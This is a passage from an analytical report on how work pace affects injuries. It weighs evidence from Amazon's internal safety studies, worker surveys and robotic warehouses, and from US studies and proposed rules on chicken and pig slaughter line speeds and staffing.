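Amazon calls the Soteria study outdated and inaccurate, and says it never used the analysis. A second team, made up of Amazon economists, reviewed the study and judged it flawed. According to the committee, the economists suggested that the injuries reflected workers' "frailty" and "intrinsic likelihood of injury".

The statistical concern is reasonable, although its wording is unfortunate. Workers who find the job physically harder may work more slowly, and so get more warnings, and may also get hurt more often. Warnings and injuries would then be correlated even if the warnings did no harm. The recorded order of events can also mislead. Someone with a sore wrist may slow down, receive a warning and report the injury only later, so the data would show the warning first.

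Frailty is a weaker explanation for why injuries fell across the whole network when Amazon paused discipline, because a rule change does not make the same people sturdier. But the pandemic also changed who came to work in those weeks, how close together they stood and probably how willing they were to sit in a first-aid room. People who could stay at home with a sore back also had less need to report it. The recordable injury rate rose from 6.6 in 2020 to 7.6 in 2021, after discipline returned, which is consistent with both Soteria's account and the end of the other emergency measures.

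Managers had asked how fast people could work without more injuries, and the team later used its model to estimate an answer. It calculated that pickers could handle 341 items an hour, up from 282, if Amazon filled every position and increased unpaid time off more than sevenfold. This result implied that staffing and rest could offset the harm from a faster pace. But the solution also included far more disciplinary warnings, which the same report had linked to injury, so the model probably did not separate causes from correlations very well.

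Two years after its first results, Soteria's team again found a link between speed and injury and proposed a slower pace in the jobs and buildings it had studied. Amazon rejected this proposal too. The second team's review led to a trial of more frequent safety meetings for new employees.

Insurance Journal's *Amazon Ignored Its Own Worker Safety Studies, Senate Report Says* (2024) notes that safety regulators in Washington State had also linked Amazon's pace to injuries. After six weeks of testimony, including criticism of Soteria, a judge threw out their citations and held that they had not shown the pace to be hazardous. The decision, which Amazon says survived an appeal, covers only particular sites and does not establish that the pace is safe. Still, this was the only time both sides' experts had to answer questions under oath, and the outcome should lower our confidence in Soteria somewhat.

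Soteria nonetheless had data on each person's work rate and each warning, which the comparisons between companies lack. Its results are consistent with the physiology of repeated exertion. They make it likely that pressure to work fast raises the risk of injury at Amazon, but I would not rely on them for the size of the effect, because a single unpublished analysis with these problems cannot establish that risk doubles after one warning.

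### Project Elderwand

In 2021 another internal team, Project Elderwand, estimated how many times in a shift a worker picking items could repeat the same movements before the risk of a back injury went up. Pickers regularly exceeded that number, so the team designed a way to keep them below it. According to the committee, Amazon tested how the change would affect "customer experience" and then decided not to adopt it.

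Amazon, by contrast, says Elderwand was a pilot to test whether forced breaks would slow the work and reduce musculoskeletal disorders, and that the breaks proved ineffective. The committee agrees that short breaks did not help, and criticises Amazon for continuing to use them. But a break is a weak substitute for a cap on repetitions, because pickers may hurry afterwards to make up the missing items and finish the shift with the same total.

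A pilot would also have to be large to detect a benefit. Amazon says that musculoskeletal disorders made up about 57% of its recordable injuries in 2024. At that share and a rate of 6.2 recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers a year, a warehouse with 1,000 full-time workers would record about nine such cases in three months. If a new rule prevented a third of them, the count would fall to six, but a difference that small often occurs by chance. A pilot that ran for only a few months would also miss most of the slow damage to tendons and discs.

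Amazon has made other changes that do not alter the target. Software in its fulfilment centres now directs people to pick and shelve goods between mid-thigh and shoulder height. Amazon reports that this reduced the cumulative forces on the lower back by 5% on average, and on the shoulder by 7%. Handling 8% more items would cancel out these modest reductions if the force per item stayed the same.

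### What workers report

Surveys can capture injuries that are missing from employers' logs. The best known, *Pain Points* (2023) by Beth Gutelius and Sanjay Pinto of the University of Illinois Chicago, covered 1,484 Amazon warehouse workers at 451 sites in 42 states. Forty-one percent said they had been injured while working at an Amazon warehouse, and 69% said they had taken unpaid time off because of pain or exhaustion in the month before the survey.

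The researchers recruited people through social media advertisements, so the survey has no conventional response rate, and an advertisement about warehouse conditions may attract people who are in pain. The 41% also covers each person's whole time at the company, so it isn't directly comparable to a yearly injury rate. Someone who works full time for two years at a rate of 6.5 has about a one in eight chance of a recordable injury. Bruises, unrecorded injuries and self-selection could all contribute to the gap between one in eight and 41%, but the survey data don't show how much each contributes.

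Oxfam used the same survey for *At Work and Under Watch* (2024) and added workers from Walmart's warehouses. About three quarters of workers at both Amazon and Walmart felt pressure to work faster at least some of the time. Yet according to the Institute for Policy Studies, Amazon's injury rate in 2023 was almost triple Walmart's. If the answers are representative, feeling rushed explains little of the difference in injury rates. Workers at one company may work much faster or lift heavier things than workers at the other, but give the same answer about feeling pressure.

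Workers' compensation claims offer another check, since they come from a separate system with its own incentives. In *Workplace Protections for Warehouse Workers*, Frumin (2022) told a House subcommittee that Washington State had put fulfilment centres in their own insurance class in 2020 after a sharp increase in claims. Frumin works for the Strategic Organizing Center and was arguing against Amazon, but the state's decision affected what employers had to pay. The decision supports the view that these centres are more dangerous than ordinary warehouses, but it does not show why.

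### Robots that bring the shelves

Pickers in a traditional warehouse walk the aisles to find each item, while those in a robotic one stand at a workstation and machines bring the shelves to them. They walk much less, but they also lose the rest that walking gave their hands. Will Evans, reporting for the US newsroom Reveal in 2020, found that robots had raised pickers' targets from about 100 items an hour, or one every 36 seconds, to as many as 400, or one every nine seconds.

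*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, by Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiran Ravindran, compares injury records from Amazon's robotic and traditional fulfilment centres. Severe injuries were about 40% less common in the robotic centres, but non-severe injuries were 77% more common. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026) reports the same pattern and an expert's warning that robots could "dictate the pace of work".

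Whether robots raise the total number of injuries depends on what share of them are severe. Suppose a traditional centre has 100 injuries, half of them severe. With robots, the severe injuries would fall from 50 to 30 and the others would rise from 50 to about 89, raising the total by 19%. If more than about two thirds of the original injuries were severe, the total would fall. Someone deciding whether robots are worth having would need to know both the number of injuries and their severity.

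Amazon did not choose at random which buildings would get robots. It uses them in centres for smaller goods, where workers handle fewer heavy boxes. Newer buildings may also have better equipment and less experienced staff. The comparison therefore reflects all the differences in how the warehouses are run, including the faster target. Robots could reduce severe injuries by removing walking and lifting, while the target increases the number of strains. The results fit this explanation but do not prove it.

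Evans got a less favourable result from Amazon's internal records for 150 warehouses between 2016 and 2019, with serious injuries about 50% more common at sites with robots. He counted injuries that put workers on light duty as serious. If those injuries follow the same pattern as the non-severe ones in the later study, the two findings may be compatible, and whether Amazon looks safer or more dangerous again depends on the definition used.

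Factory robots, by contrast, have been linked to fewer injuries. In *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (2022), Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues compared US areas whose industries had adopted robots to different degrees. A one-standard-deviation increase in robot exposure was associated with about 1.2 fewer injuries per 100 workers a year. They also followed individual workers in Germany and found that the workers' jobs became less physically demanding.

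The difference makes sense given which part of the job each machine takes over. A welding robot does the hot, heavy task itself, and the person who used to do it does something else or leaves. A shelf-carrying robot does the walking but leaves the reaching and grasping to a human, who now does them more often. Robots that can also pick the item would be closer to the welding robot, but they may still set the pace for the people who handle what they can't.

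### Other companies and other causes

Most of this research concerns Amazon, because the company is so large and because reporters and senators have obtained its documents. Few studies elsewhere examine a quota directly. In an early exception, at the start of the 1990s, NIOSH ergonomists investigated a grocery warehouse in Columbus, Ohio, where workers collected cases against computer-set time standards. They found a high risk of back injury and concluded that the standards encouraged excessive exertion. They had measured the lifting, but their conclusion was an expert judgement about a single site, with no comparison group working without standards. Still, the case shows that the problem is older than Amazon's scanners and can arise in a quite different kind of warehouse.

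Current records from other companies are less informative about pace. The Institute for Policy Studies reports that Amazon's 2023 injury rate was more than 1.5 times that of TJX, a discount clothing retailer. Together with the Walmart figure, this implies roughly 6.5 injuries per 100 workers at Amazon, just over 4 at TJX and a little over 2 at Walmart. OSHA's files don't show how fast people work at each company or what happens to those who fall behind, so researchers can't attribute the differences to quotas from these files alone.

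Working hours are another likely cause. The committee cites Dembe and colleagues, who found that jobs with overtime had a 61% higher injury hazard than jobs without it. Experience also matters, since new workers have not yet learned how to move safely or which warnings to take seriously. An Amazon witness in the Washington case criticised a separate internal study of injuries for leaving out how long workers had been in the job.

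Adjusting for these factors can instead lead a study to underestimate the effect of quotas on injuries, because a quota may cause injuries partly through them. If a warehouse dismisses its slowest workers and others quit from exhaustion, it will always have many beginners. A study that compared only people with equal experience would then miss the injuries that the quota causes by driving out experienced staff. Similarly, comparing robotic sites only with each other would hide much of the effect of the higher targets that robots make possible.

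A better test would change only the target. An employer with many similar warehouses could randomly choose half of them and suspend discipline for slow work there for a year or more, while keeping hours, staffing and medical treatment the same. Amazon has enough warehouses to do this and already collects nearly all the data the trial would need.

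## Does a faster slaughter line injure more workers?

Pace is easier to study in slaughterhouses than in warehouses, because a conveyor sets the speed, federal rules cap it, and anyone with a watch can measure it. The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), the US agency that inspects meat, normally lets chicken plants in its newer inspection system run at up to 140 birds a minute, or up to 175 with a line-speed waiver. Pig plants are normally limited to 1,106 animals an hour, or one every 3.3 seconds, though some have run faster in trials. FSIS paid researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, to find out whether faster lines are harder on workers, and their chicken and pig studies both came out in January 2025.

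### Line speed and piece rate

Line speed is the number of animals that pass along the line each minute. A plant can raise it without raising anyone's piece rate, the number of animals each person handles per minute, by adding people. If four people evenly share 140 birds a minute, each handles 35. If the line speeds up to 175 birds a minute and a fifth person joins, each still handles 35, but without the fifth person, each handles nearly 44.

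The legal limit applies to the evisceration line, where the plant removes the organs and cleans and inspects the carcass, mostly by machine. The hardest handwork happens before this stage, when workers hang live birds on shackles, and after it, when they cut and debone the meat. A plant that eviscerates more birds can speed up the later lines, but it can also open extra ones, lengthen the shift, buy machines or add people. The effect on each worker depends on which of these the plant chooses.

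### Chicken plants at 140 to 175 birds a minute

For the poultry study, Harris-Adamson and colleagues surveyed 1,047 workers at 11 plants between November 2023 and April 2024. Four plants ran at about 142 birds a minute, three at about 162 and four at 175. The researchers filmed 480 workers, counted the items each one handled, and calculated a hand-activity score for 456 of them. They again treated any score above 1.0 as high risk.

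Roughly four in five workers were at high risk (81% in the study's summary, 83% in its detailed results for the 456 workers). About a fifth scored above 2.0, the level associated with a tripled risk of carpal tunnel syndrome in the international cohort.

The average score did not rise with line speed, but it did rise with piece rate. For the comparison by piece rate, the researchers divided the workers in each job into thirds:

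| Average hand-activity score | Slowest group | Middle group | Fastest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All jobs, by line speed | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| All jobs, by piece rate | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Hanging live birds, by line speed | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Hanging live birds, by piece rate | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Rehanging chilled birds, by line speed | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Rehanging chilled birds, by piece rate | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

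For live hanging, staffing explains why the faster plants did no worse. The slowest plants had an average of 6.1 people on a hanging line that moved at 149 birds a minute, while the fastest had 7.8 people on a line that moved at 182. Filmed workers each hung 27.8 birds a minute at the slowest plants and 25.7 at the fastest. With only 6.1 people, each hanger at the fastest plants would have had to hang about 22% more birds than one at the slowest.

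The pattern is less clear for rehanging, in which people put carcasses back on shackles after chilling. The fastest plants ran this line more slowly than the slowest plants did, at 101 birds a minute instead of 113, but with fewer people, 3.6 instead of 4.9. Dividing birds by people gives 28 birds a minute per person at the fastest plants and 23 at the slowest, but the films showed 29 at the fastest and 31 at the slowest. Averages taken across several plants can mislead in this way, and people may not share a line evenly. Someone who knew only the line speed and the number of workers would have wrongly concluded that each person handled more birds at the fastest plants.

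Despite the extra staff, workers in several cutting jobs still handled more pieces at the faster plants. These were the people who processed breasts, shoulders and wings, or tenders. Breast and shoulder work were also among the jobs with the highest scores. The samples for individual jobs were too small to show whether line speed raised these scores, but the higher piece counts weaken any claim that the plants had fully compensated for faster lines.

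For stackers, who lift boxes onto pallets, the problem was back strain instead. A typical box weighed 40 pounds, and 31 of the 32 stackers assessed exceeded the researchers' limit for back strain. At the fastest plants, 10 of 25 stackers reported moderate to severe back pain in the past year, compared with 3 of 20 at the slowest. With so few people, that difference could easily be due to chance.

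Pain in the arms and hands was common regardless of line speed. Of the 840 workers who answered the question, 380 (45%) had experienced moderate to severe pain in the past year, although the figure in the study's summary is 40%. The share was 48% at the slowest plants and 47% at the fastest.

The summary also says that 44% of workers with moderate to severe pain had not told their supervisor or the plant's nurse. But the 44% is 260 of the 593 workers who had any work-related pain lasting more than a day, however mild. About half of the 260 said the pain was very mild or that they could take care of it themselves. Only 7% said they feared getting into trouble or losing their job, though others may not have wanted to admit this in an interview at the plant.

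The researchers also tested the air for peracetic acid, which plants use to kill bacteria on carcasses and which irritates the eyes and lungs. Thirteen of 61 samples exceeded the recommended short-term limit of 0.4 parts per million, with no clear relation to line speed. Fans at one rehanging station lowered the level from 0.82 to 0.60 parts per million.

### How large an effect the poultry study could have missed

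All 11 plants held waivers, including those that ran at about 140. The researchers had wanted to measure each plant at two speeds, but the plants could not arrange this, so the study compared different plants. The researchers also had no measurements from before the plants sped up, because FSIS had not required any when it granted the waivers.

Plants differ in many ways besides speed, including the size of their birds. Birds averaged 7.6 pounds in the slowest group of plants, 9.1 in the middle group and 8.3 in the fastest. The middle group therefore moved about 1,470 pounds of chicken a minute, slightly more than the fastest group. One worker told the researchers that people get tired when the chickens are bigger, and a limit on birds per minute does not restrict the birds' weight.

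The study is also fairly imprecise. The average scores at the fastest and slowest plants differed by only 0.01, but the standard error was about 0.1, so the true difference could plausibly be as large as 0.2 in either direction. In the earlier live-hanging example, a 25% increase in exertions, from 20 to 25 a minute at constant force, raised the score by 0.16. Going from 140 to 175 birds a minute is also a 25% increase, so the study could have missed the full effect of the faster line even if no plant had added staff. The evidence that staffing helped comes from the counts of workers and birds, not from the similar scores.

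### Pig plants at two speeds each

The pig study has a stronger design because each plant served as its own comparison. Harris-Adamson and colleagues surveyed 574 workers at six plants that had permission to exceed the usual limit of 1,106 pigs an hour. Each plant ran at the limit in one week and at its faster trial speed in another, in random order. The researchers measured 472 workers in both weeks. Trial speeds averaged 1,232 pigs an hour (11% above the limit) at three plants and 1,363 (23% above) at the other three.

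Across all the plants, the share of workers with a score above 1.0 was 44.7% at the normal speed and 46.1% at the faster one. This small change conceals large ones in opposite directions:

| Plant | Above 1.0 at normal speed | Above 1.0 at trial speed | Workers who moved above 1.0 | Workers who dropped to 1.0 or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58% | 65% | 13 | 7 |
| B | 38% | 64% | 18 | 2 |
| C | 37% | 22% | 7 | 19 |
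| D | 53% | 47% | 10 | 16 |
| E | 35% | 28% | 6 | 11 |
| F | 45% | 49% | 14 | 7 |

The rise at plant B and the fall at plant C were statistically significant, and the other four plants showed no clear change. The faster line may still have had an effect at those four. At plant A, for example, the interval for the effect of 100 extra pigs an hour ranged from a 59% fall in the odds of a high score to a nearly twelvefold rise, which is too wide to show whether the faster line raised or lowered those odds.

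Piece rates help to explain the pattern. Plant B had some of the highest piece rates of the six plants in every area, and plant C had some of the lowest. Across all the plants, the average piece rate rose by only 2% to 3% in each area during the faster week, far less than the line speed. The plants apparently handled most of the extra pigs by adding people or spreading the work differently. So the study mostly tested a faster line with these adjustments, and offers little evidence about what would happen without them.

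In a group with 45% of its workers at high risk, the 7% rise in the odds of a high score for each extra item a minute would raise that share to about 47%, and five extra items a minute would raise it to about 53%. When the researchers compared each worker only with themselves, the odds rose by 28% for each extra item a minute. That estimate depends on the 128 workers whose scores crossed 1.0 between the two weeks, but it is less affected by differences in strength, age and experience, which hardly change for one person in a fortnight.

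The cutting and packing area again had the highest scores. There, 21 workers moved above 1.0 in the faster week and 10 moved the other way. The difference was not statistically significant, but it was in the same direction as the results for cutting jobs in the chicken plants.

The result for pain was more worrying. The odds of moderate to severe arm or hand pain were 31% higher for every additional 100 pigs an hour in trial speed. Across the study, 43% of workers had such pain, and a 31% increase in the odds would raise that to about 50%. But workers reported pain over the previous 12 months, so the result can't show how pain changed from week to week. It reflects differences between plants with different trial speeds, and because there were only six plants, one that is unusually hard on its workers could change the result considerably.

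Similar caution applies to the summary's finding that scores rose more per 100 extra pigs at the three plants with the fastest trials. Everyone in a plant worked at the same two speeds, so the estimate compares only three plants. Across those plants combined, the share of workers above 1.0 fell slightly, from 44.6% to 42.2%.

### What the risk score can prove

Piece rate is linked to risk partly because of how risk is calculated. The hand-activity score includes repetition, so hanging more birds raises the score whether or not anyone gets hurt. The link is not completely automatic, because force also counts and a practised worker may need fewer movements per bird. These results measure how much strain a higher piece rate adds, while the evidence that such strain leads to injury comes from the earlier cohorts.

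Reported pain does not depend on the formula, and in the poultry study it did not rise with piece rate. Moderate to severe pain affected 41% of workers with the lowest piece rates, 43% in the middle group and 40% with the highest. This weakens the case against a high piece rate, though the study was too small for this result to count heavily. The cohort's results suggest that moving from a score of 1.1 to 1.3 would raise the rate of carpal tunnel syndrome by about 15%. An effect of that size on pain would not have shown up in the poultry study, because its estimate was compatible with anything from half to one and a half times the odds.

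People who cannot bear the work also leave, so a survey of current workers misses them. Turnover averaged 86% in 2023 at the seven chicken plants that supplied figures. Seventy percent of workers recalled having pain when they started the job, and almost a quarter of those still had it. At the slowest plants, 35% of workers had been there for at least five years, compared with 18% at the fastest. Faster work may have driven more people out, or the fast plants may have hired more people recently.

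Another problem is that both studies measured the staffing that managers chose to provide while researchers were in the building. The poultry team spent three days at each plant, after video meetings with its managers. The companies had a stake in the outcome, and a plant had to take part to keep its waiver. In the pig study, managers could adjust staffing to the line speed, though the researchers asked them to keep it typical. Nobody has shown that managers added people for the visits. But researchers cannot tell from several days of filming how often a line is short of workers in an ordinary month, and some poultry workers said the job was harder when it was.

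Speed may also make it harder for workers to do things that reduce force. The Johns Hopkins Center for a Livable Future (2026), in a comment on a proposal to raise the line speed limit for chicken, cites a 2021 study in which line workers knew that sharpening their knives or adjusting their posture could protect them, but felt unable to do either because of the pace. Workers in a plant with good knives may therefore still be pressing hard with blunt ones, and a score based on ten minutes of film may miss some of this.

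### Injury records at plants with waivers

Injury logs cover the whole year, which a brief visit cannot do. The California Department of Public Health's *Poultry slaughter establishment injury rates in the US* (2026) matched the logs that employers send to OSHA with the list of plants that had waivers. It covers 135 chicken plants across the country, 44 of them with waivers, from 2017 to 2023. Injury rates fell at both kinds of plant, but the plants with waivers had a higher average rate every year.

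FSIS began granting the current set of waivers in October 2018, so they cannot explain a gap that already existed in 2017. Perhaps plants that had more injuries for other reasons, such as more deboning by hand, were also more likely to seek waivers.

Or some of the waiver plants may already have been running fast. According to the National Chicken Council's *Independent Study Finds No Correlation between Poultry Evisceration Line Speed and Worker Safety*, 20 of the 53 plants that received waivers came from an older pilot programme, and some first got waivers under the Clinton administration. If the 44 plants in the California analysis are all among those 53, between 11 and 20 of them came from the pilot. The 2017 gap is therefore compatible with an effect of speed but is not evidence for one. Comparing the remaining waiver plants before and after they sped up would be more informative, but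 the researchers had no dates for individual waivers.

They also had no data on line speeds or piece rates, and a waiver permits a plant to run faster but doesn't require it to. Four of the 11 waiver plants in the poultry study ran at 145 birds a minute or less. If many other waiver plants do the same, the comparison will understate any effect of speed. Better recording could have the opposite effect, by making plants with good medical programmes look more dangerous, as the California Department of Public Health acknowledges.

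The kinds of injury are more suggestive than the overall rates. In 2023, small repeated movements caused 104 of the 595 injuries (17%) among production workers at waiver plants, and 76 of 921 (8%) at other plants. They caused 52.8% of overexertion injuries at waiver plants and 33.6% elsewhere. The analysis gives this second pair of percentages more prominence but describes them as shares of reported injuries. Overexertion injuries make up only about a third of production workers' injuries at waiver plants and a quarter elsewhere.

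A larger share of repetitive-motion injuries doesn't prove a higher risk, because a plant could reach it by preventing cuts and falls. But waiver plants also had more injuries per worker overall. If that holds for production workers too, their rate of repetitive-motion injuries was at least twice as high as at other plants. A higher piece rate should produce this type of injury, but the difference might equally come from a larger share of jobs in deboning, which the researchers could not rule out.

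Three of the five people who wrote the analysis had also worked on the San Francisco studies, so it is not a fully independent check. It also misreports the poultry study's figure of more than 80% as the share of workers who reported working in pain, when it was the share with high risk scores.

The poultry study compared waiver plants with one another, while the California researchers compared waiver plants with all other plants. The results could both be correct if waiver plants are harder on their workers than other plants for reasons unrelated to the speed of the evisceration line, or if the plants were better staffed during the researchers' visits than during the rest of the year.

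### Can staffing make a faster line safe?

The chicken industry interprets the poultry study to mean that line speed is harmless if a plant has enough workers. The National Chicken Council, its trade association, urged FSIS to let all chicken plants run at 175 birds a minute. Bloomberg Government's *USDA Line Speed Plan Tests Guardrails of Worker Safety Agency* reports that the Trump administration is using the same research to support permanently faster lines.

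Two findings support this reading. Live hangers at the fastest plants had no higher piece rate than those at the slowest, and plant C cut its workers' risk while speeding up. If the number of items per person stays the same, there is little reason to expect a faster conveyor to do much damage to wrists. But the reading depends entirely on that condition, which did not hold in several of the cutting jobs. Plant C was also the only one of six pig plants that clearly improved.

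The National Chicken Council adds that the poultry industry's injury rate has fallen by 89%, to 2.6 per 100 full-time workers, over 30 years in which lines got faster. This argument has the same flaw as Amazon's about faster deliveries, because better machines and safer floors could have lowered the overall injury rate even if a higher piece rate was causing more injuries.

The rate of 2.6 also looks low compared with the workers' own accounts. In the poultry study, 120 of about 1,040 workers, or roughly 12 in every 100, had taken time off in the past year because of work-related pain. The two figures should differ, because the study focused on jobs that are hard on the hands, while the industry's figure covers the whole workforce. But employers can't record an absence as work-related if they never learn the reason for it, and many of these workers had not reported their pain.

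Unions and their allies doubt that plants will have enough staff. The United Food and Commercial Workers, which represents many slaughterhouse workers, sued over a 2019 rule that let some pig plants choose their own line speeds. The union argued that removing the limit would make the plants less safe for workers, according to FSIS's *Maximum Line Speed Under the New Swine Slaughter Inspection System* (2026). Safe Food Coalition's *Comments on Proposed Rule* (2026) objects that the proposed chicken limit of 175 birds per minute comes "with no corresponding safeguards" for workers. The proposal would also end the yearly statements that plants must submit about their worker-safety programmes, according to the National Chicken Council's *FSIS Line Speed Proposed Rule Publishes in Federal Register* (2026).

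The poultry study gives this objection considerable support. In its model, a hanging line at 145 birds a minute needs at least seven people to keep the score at 1.0 or below, and a line at 175 needs at least nine. Both lines would need more people if force were held constant, as in the earlier example. The slowest plants ran their lines slightly above 145 with 6.1 people, and the fastest ran theirs slightly above 175 with 7.8. Both groups were therefore about one person short on each line, even while the researchers were watching.

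Plants with 86% turnover may struggle to fill two more hanging jobs on every line and keep them filled. If they can't, slowing the line is the surest way to reduce how many birds each person has to hang. A cap on line speed is a crude way to protect workers, because it doesn't account for how many people share the work or how heavy the birds are. But if the cap were removed without setting a staffing level or a maximum piece rate, workers' protection would depend on how many people each plant chose to hire.

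## Who decides how fast a slaughter line may run?

US line-speed limits exist to give government inspectors time to look at each carcass. Federal law requires an inspection of every pig, chicken and turkey that a plant slaughters for general sale, so the line may run no faster than the inspectors can work. The limits can also protect the people who hang and cut the animals by slowing their work, but only as a side effect.

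At 140 birds a minute, a chicken passes the inspector every 0.43 seconds, and at 175 one passes every 0.34 seconds. FSIS's proposed rule, *Maximum Line Speed Rates for Young Chicken and Turkey Establishments* (2026), would define the maximum line speed as the speed at which an inspector can still examine carcasses effectively. The maximum would apply at the point of inspection, as it already does in practice.

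### How the limits loosened

Under traditional inspection, FSIS puts up to seven inspectors on a pig line, and a fully staffed line may run at 1,106 pigs an hour. In 1997 the agency began a pilot in 20 chicken, five turkey and five pig plants that gave part of the inspection work to the companies. Plant employees sorted the carcasses and trimmed off defects before a government inspector saw the carcasses. Because fewer of the carcasses reaching inspectors had defects, FSIS concluded that inspectors could keep up with a faster line.

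The pilot became the model for a permanent, optional system for poultry, which FSIS (2014) presented as a way to reduce pathogens, use its staff better and remove obstacles to innovation. In 2012, FSIS had proposed a limit of 175 birds a minute for chickens, but the final rule set it at 140. The 20 pilot plants received waivers to continue at up to 175. The president of the National Chicken Council, an industry group, complained about the lower limit, saying that "politics have trumped sound science".

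In a petition to FSIS, the National Chicken Council (2017) called the limit of 140 birds a minute arbitrary, since the agency had itself found that the pilot plants could keep food safe at 175. The council added that the limit had deterred many plants from joining. The limit was close to the pilot plants' average of 131, the speed FSIS knew best, but the council had a point, because nobody had shown that inspection began to fail above 140.

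FSIS answered in 2018 by offering other chicken plants waivers to run at up to 175 birds per minute. The 20 pilot plants also had to meet the new criteria, within 120 days of receiving their new waiver letters. FSIS stopped taking applications in March 2020, saying it had enough data to write a rule. Branches of the United Food and Commercial Workers sued over the waivers, and in July 2022 FSIS began requiring the plants to send worker-safety data every month. The union dropped its case in 2023. The poultry study of 11 plants came out of this dispute.

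For pigs, FSIS went further: its rule of 1 October 2019 created a similar optional system and removed the cap for plants that joined. The agency reasoned that a plant's equipment, the size and health of its pigs and the need to keep carcasses clean would limit the speed anyway. FSIS's *Maximum Line Speed Under the New Swine Slaughter Inspection System (NSIS)* (2026) reports that in 2013 the five pilot plants, which were free to exceed the old limit of 1,106 pigs an hour, ran at between 885 and 1,295 and averaged 1,099. The pilot therefore gave FSIS little experience of lines much faster than the old limit.

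### The 2021 ruling

The United Food and Commercial Workers challenged the pork rule in the federal district court in Minnesota, objecting to the removal of the cap and the reduction in government inspectors. On 31 March 2021 the court ruled for the union on the cap. It found FSIS's decision "arbitrary and capricious", the legal phrase for a decision that ignores an important part of the problem or lacks a proper explanation. A court can strike down a rule on this ground even if the rule might be sensible.

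FSIS acknowledged that it had invited comments on how the rule would affect plant workers' safety and then failed to consider them. It argued in its defence that it had no authority over worker safety. But it had long held that it could consider how its rules affected workers, even though it could not make rules solely to protect them. The court found that the public had no way of knowing about this distinction, and criticised the agency for not explaining why it had changed its position. The rule was also inconsistent with FSIS's defence, because it required plants to attest each year that they had a programme to monitor work-related conditions, a burden that related only to worker safety.

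The court cancelled only the part of the rule that removed the cap on line speed. It left in place the new inspection system, which uses fewer inspectors. From 30 June 2021, pork plants in that system again had to run at no more than 1,106 pigs an hour.

The judge did not find that faster lines injure workers or that FSIS must cap line speeds. The agency could have considered the comments, explained its reasoning and removed the cap again, but it decided to collect data first.

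### The trial in six pork plants

In November 2021, FSIS and OSHA announced a time-limited trial in which pork plants in the new system could apply to run faster while they experimented with staffing, automation and job design. Between March and August 2022, FSIS granted waivers to six plants, with maximum speeds of 1,206 to 1,450 pigs an hour. Together, the six plants slaughtered about 19% of the country's market hogs in 2024.

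The first data were too limited to show how speed affected workers. FSIS changed the waiver terms in February 2024 so that researchers could measure force, repetition and pain, and the pig study followed in January 2025. Two months later, the US Department of Agriculture announced that it would extend the waivers and start work on a rule to raise the limits.

A plant could enter the trial only if OSHA had not cited it in the previous three years and it was neither under inspection nor contesting a citation. FSIS argues that the six plants in the trial resemble the others likely to speed up, because they are all large, high-volume operations. But the two groups may differ in how well they protect workers. The proposed rule would drop the OSHA condition, so plants with worse records could also run faster.

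FSIS also used the trial to check whether faster lines make meat less safe. On average, 1.63% of the chilled carcasses that the six plants tested had Salmonella, almost the same as the 1.66% in a national survey from 2010 and 2011. The plants also broke most of the sanitation rules FSIS examined less often than large traditional plants did. FSIS compared them over two periods, May 2020 to June 2021 and March 2022 to February 2025, and the six plants were allowed to exceed the old limit of 1,106 in both. The comparison leaves out the eight months in between, when they had to obey that limit, so it doesn't show what happened when the same plants sped up.

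The evidence for chicken is somewhat better. According to FSIS, a peer-reviewed study of data from 2018 and 2019 compared plants with and without waivers and found no significant increase in Salmonella at the faster ones.

### What FSIS proposed in February 2026

FSIS published two proposed rules on 19 February 2026, one for poultry and one for pork. They would change the limits for plants in the new inspection systems as follows:

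| Animal | Current limit | Proposed limit | Time between animals at the current limit | Time between animals at the proposed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chickens | 140 a minute | 175 a minute | 0.43 seconds | 0.34 seconds |
| Turkeys | 55 a minute | 60 a minute | 1.09 seconds | 1.00 second |
| Pigs | 1,106 an hour | None | 3.3 seconds | Up to the plant |

For turkeys, the agency relies on data from one plant that already has a waiver to run at 60 birds a minute. For pigs, it expects practical limits to remain because the animals are large to handle and most carcasses have to chill before workers cut them up, so a plant can't slaughter more than its coolers will hold.

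Under the proposed text, the inspector in charge could still order a plant to slow down, but only if the plant is failing to keep carcasses clean or the inspector can't examine each one properly. If two people were missing from the hanging line, the inspector could not slow it to protect the remaining workers.

Both proposals would also abolish the yearly statements about worker-safety programmes. FSIS estimates that this would save the whole pork industry $63.04 a year, because each statement takes about two minutes. Workers may also lose little, because plants had to declare that they had a monitoring programme but not that it worked, and FSIS passed the statements to OSHA without evaluating them.

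### What the estimated benefit leaves out

FSIS estimates that the pork rule would bring a net benefit of $105.6 million to $407.6 million a year, with a midpoint estimate of $253.4 million. In the midpoint estimate, companies would save $261.6 million in production costs and spend $9.7 million, nearly all of it on extra workers. FSIS would save another $1.6 million because it would need fewer inspectors.

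The estimate does not count injuries or the medical treatment, compensation claims, lost workdays and pain that follow from them, so its result is the same as if faster lines had no effect on them.

The total might still be positive if it included injuries. If each extra injury cost $50,000 in treatment, lost pay and lost output, it would take about 5,070 extra injuries a year to cancel the midpoint benefit. That would be an enormous rise, roughly 240 at each of the 21 plants that FSIS expects to speed up. But a positive total can hide the fact that companies and perhaps shoppers would receive the savings while injured workers would bear much of the harm.

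The savings are also very uncertain and could easily fall outside the range FSIS gives. The agency assumes that the 21 plants, which slaughter 73.4% of US market hogs, would each speed up by 15% over ten years. Multiplying these figures gives an 11% gain in efficiency across the industry. With this gain, the agency's simple supply and demand model shows the retail price of pork falling from $4.87 to $4.73 a pound and annual production costs falling by $508 million by the tenth year. Spread over the decade and discounted, the savings come to about $262 million a year, or $2.03 a pig. But the model starts from the retail price, which includes much more than slaughter, and its supply curve implies that producers would provide 9.7 billion pounds of pork even if the price were zero. FSIS has asked for comments on the method.

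FSIS assumes that plants already in the new system will add four workers per line on each shift, because the plants in the trial added three to five. If a line speeds up by 15%, four more workers are enough to keep the piece rate constant only if no more than about 27 people shared the work before (4 ÷ 0.15). A large pork plant has many more slaughtering and cutting workers than that. The trial plants kept piece rates almost level, so they must have spread the work in other ways too, but plants outside the trial may not do the same.

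According to FSIS's figures, doubling the number of new hires would cost about $9.5 million more a year and reduce the midpoint net benefit by less than 4%. But the proposed rule would not require a plant to hire anyone.

### May FSIS take workers into account?

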